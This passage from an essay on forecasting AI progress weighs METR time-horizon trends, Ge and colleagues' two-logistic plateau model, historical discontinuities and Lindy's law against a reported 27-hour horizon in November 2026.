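Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a jump in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. Reasoning models fit the pattern, since they brought both a higher score and a steeper trend.

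Some of the jumps came from gradual progress on another measure. Aircraft got faster every year, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919 because no aircraft could fly the 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did, the record speed jumped about fourfold. Grace thinks people could plausibly have predicted a similar jump, from intercontinental missiles, by watching the speed of rockets. The experiments on thinking time were the same kind of early sign for reasoning models, although they didn't show when the jump would come.

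Fast progress after a jump can also end abruptly. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for 40 years. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year after that, but it has not risen since 1976, so anyone who extended the faster rate in the 1970s would have been badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) attributes the record's history to three or four generations of engine. The last generation reached its limit at about 2,200 miles per hour, and no one was willing to pay for another.

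### A model that predicted a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that AI could level off in much the same way. They used METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and modelled the time horizon $h$ of a model released on date $d$ as

$$h(d)=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big[1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big]$$

Here $b$ is base capability, which comes from pretraining and other training that doesn't involve reasoning. The quality of the model's reasoning is $r$, which is zero for models without reasoning. Both are logistic curves with a ceiling of 1, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are fitted constants.

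The model multiplies base capability by reasoning, so reasoning can keep the total growing quickly while base capability levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced logistic curves grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last curve's midpoint. Burg and Ausubel also use S-curves to describe transistors, but Ge and colleagues include no curve after reasoning, so their forecast assumes that no further breakthrough of that size will come.

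Their fit put the midpoint for base capability at November 21, 2024, and for reasoning at June 6, 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattened.

The model fitted the existing data better than METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the model. It has more parameters, and Ge and colleagues scored the curves by squared error in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons determine almost the entire score. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a doubling from 2 to 4 seconds the same weight as one from 2 to 4 hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous. As with the Nordhaus formula, a model can fit past data closely and still forecast very poorly.

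The midpoints make it possible to test the forecast against later results. On July 3, 2026, both logistic curves were past their midpoints and therefore above half their ceilings. Each could less than double after that, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold. Extending METR's old doubling time from a 50-minute horizon in February 2025 gives about 4.2 hours for July 3. From there, the two-curve model should level off below 17 hours.

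In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, which is above that ceiling and far above METR's old exponential. The ceiling is approximate, but horizons were still growing quickly, so the forecast plateau did not appear. Astral Codex Ten had already noted in May that the first model released after the analysis was well above the two-curve forecast.

Progress without written reasoning is also evidence against the base curve. That curve has its midpoint in 2024, so it could at most double afterwards. But the horizon without written reasoning probably grew at least fivefold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The test is imperfect because the questions were different from METR's and both models had gone through reasoning training.

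Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own. They also expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough came. Someone could defend the model by adding a third curve that began in 2026, but if any continued growth is treated as proof of another breakthrough, no result could count against the model.

### Are future shifts already in the trend?

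People who trust the trend argue that it already reflects past paradigm shifts. AI's growth rate since 2019 includes the gains from larger pretraining runs, instruction tuning and reasoning. Extending that rate assumes that developers will keep finding comparable improvements, so a forecaster who raised the estimate to account for the next one would count it twice.

Astral Codex Ten also points to a record of premature predictions that growth would level off. Forecasters repeatedly expected solar installations to stop accelerating, and United Nations projections repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off. For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age $a$ ends within the next $t$ years is

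$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

If AI's growth is dated from 2019, the trend was seven years old in May 2026, and its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%. But the essay applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, which for AI was 2024, when growth sped up. The faster rate was about two years old in May 2026, so the chance of another change within two years was about 50%. Lindy's law therefore supports continued growth much more strongly than continued growth at the current rate.

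The case for the trend is stronger if progress comes from many small improvements. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, attributes gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If a period's growth comes from about 100 independent improvements of similar size, it will typically vary by about 10% from one period to the next, compared with almost 60% if it comes from three.

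Sceptics reply that three large shifts in about seven years are too few to average. If such shifts arrived at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next two years would be

$$e^{-2\times3/7}\approx42\%$$

A gap like that would not stop progress immediately, because developers can keep improving a method for years after it appears. But it does show how little we can infer from three events about when the next one will come.

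Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. They define a true shift as something like a completely new architecture, and they count longer reasoning as an evolution of the present approach. By that definition, the trend since 2019 includes no true shift, so it can't show what effect one would have. They also expect developers to look harder for a new approach when the current one reaches its limit, which would make a long gap between the two less likely than if shifts came at random.

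Experts in other fields have not been good at picking the next important method either. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, published in 2017, found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of naming breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests watching how quickly technologies are becoming economically feasible instead of concentrating on scientific advances.

Research following new breakthroughs may also be peaking sooner. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks active research ideas in computer science over 36 years. Each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field could support, but after later breakthroughs the number of active ideas levelled off earlier and then declined more sharply. Work on large language models already shows signs of a downturn, although the data since 2022 are too thin for a firm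 conclusion, according to the paper. The number of active ideas also does not measure AI capability, which rose quickly over the same years.

Progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which is a problem for both sides. If the old trend had fully accounted for future shifts, progress would have stayed on it when reasoning models arrived. The sceptics were right that no one could predict the size of the next shift from a few past ones, but those who expected a plateau were wrong, because progress rose above the trend.

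People who trust the trend should change their minds if time horizons stall while compute and research effort keep growing. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach about 290 hours two years later if it doubled every seven months. If it were still 27 hours, the forecast would be too high by almost four typical errors with a $\hat K$ of 0.3, but by fewer than two with a $\hat K$ of 0.6. A forecaster who accepts the larger value can dismiss even a complete two-year halt as ordinary forecast error, so they need to choose the value in advance.

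Sceptics should change their view if horizons keep doubling at least once every seven months for several years without a new main method, and they need to say beforehand what would count as a new main method. METR's report on Anthropic may be early evidence of this kind, since it tentatively attributes most of the company's current acceleration to help from AI rather than to a new way of training. The record since September 2024 isn't enough to decide the question, because developers were still expanding reasoning training for much of that time.
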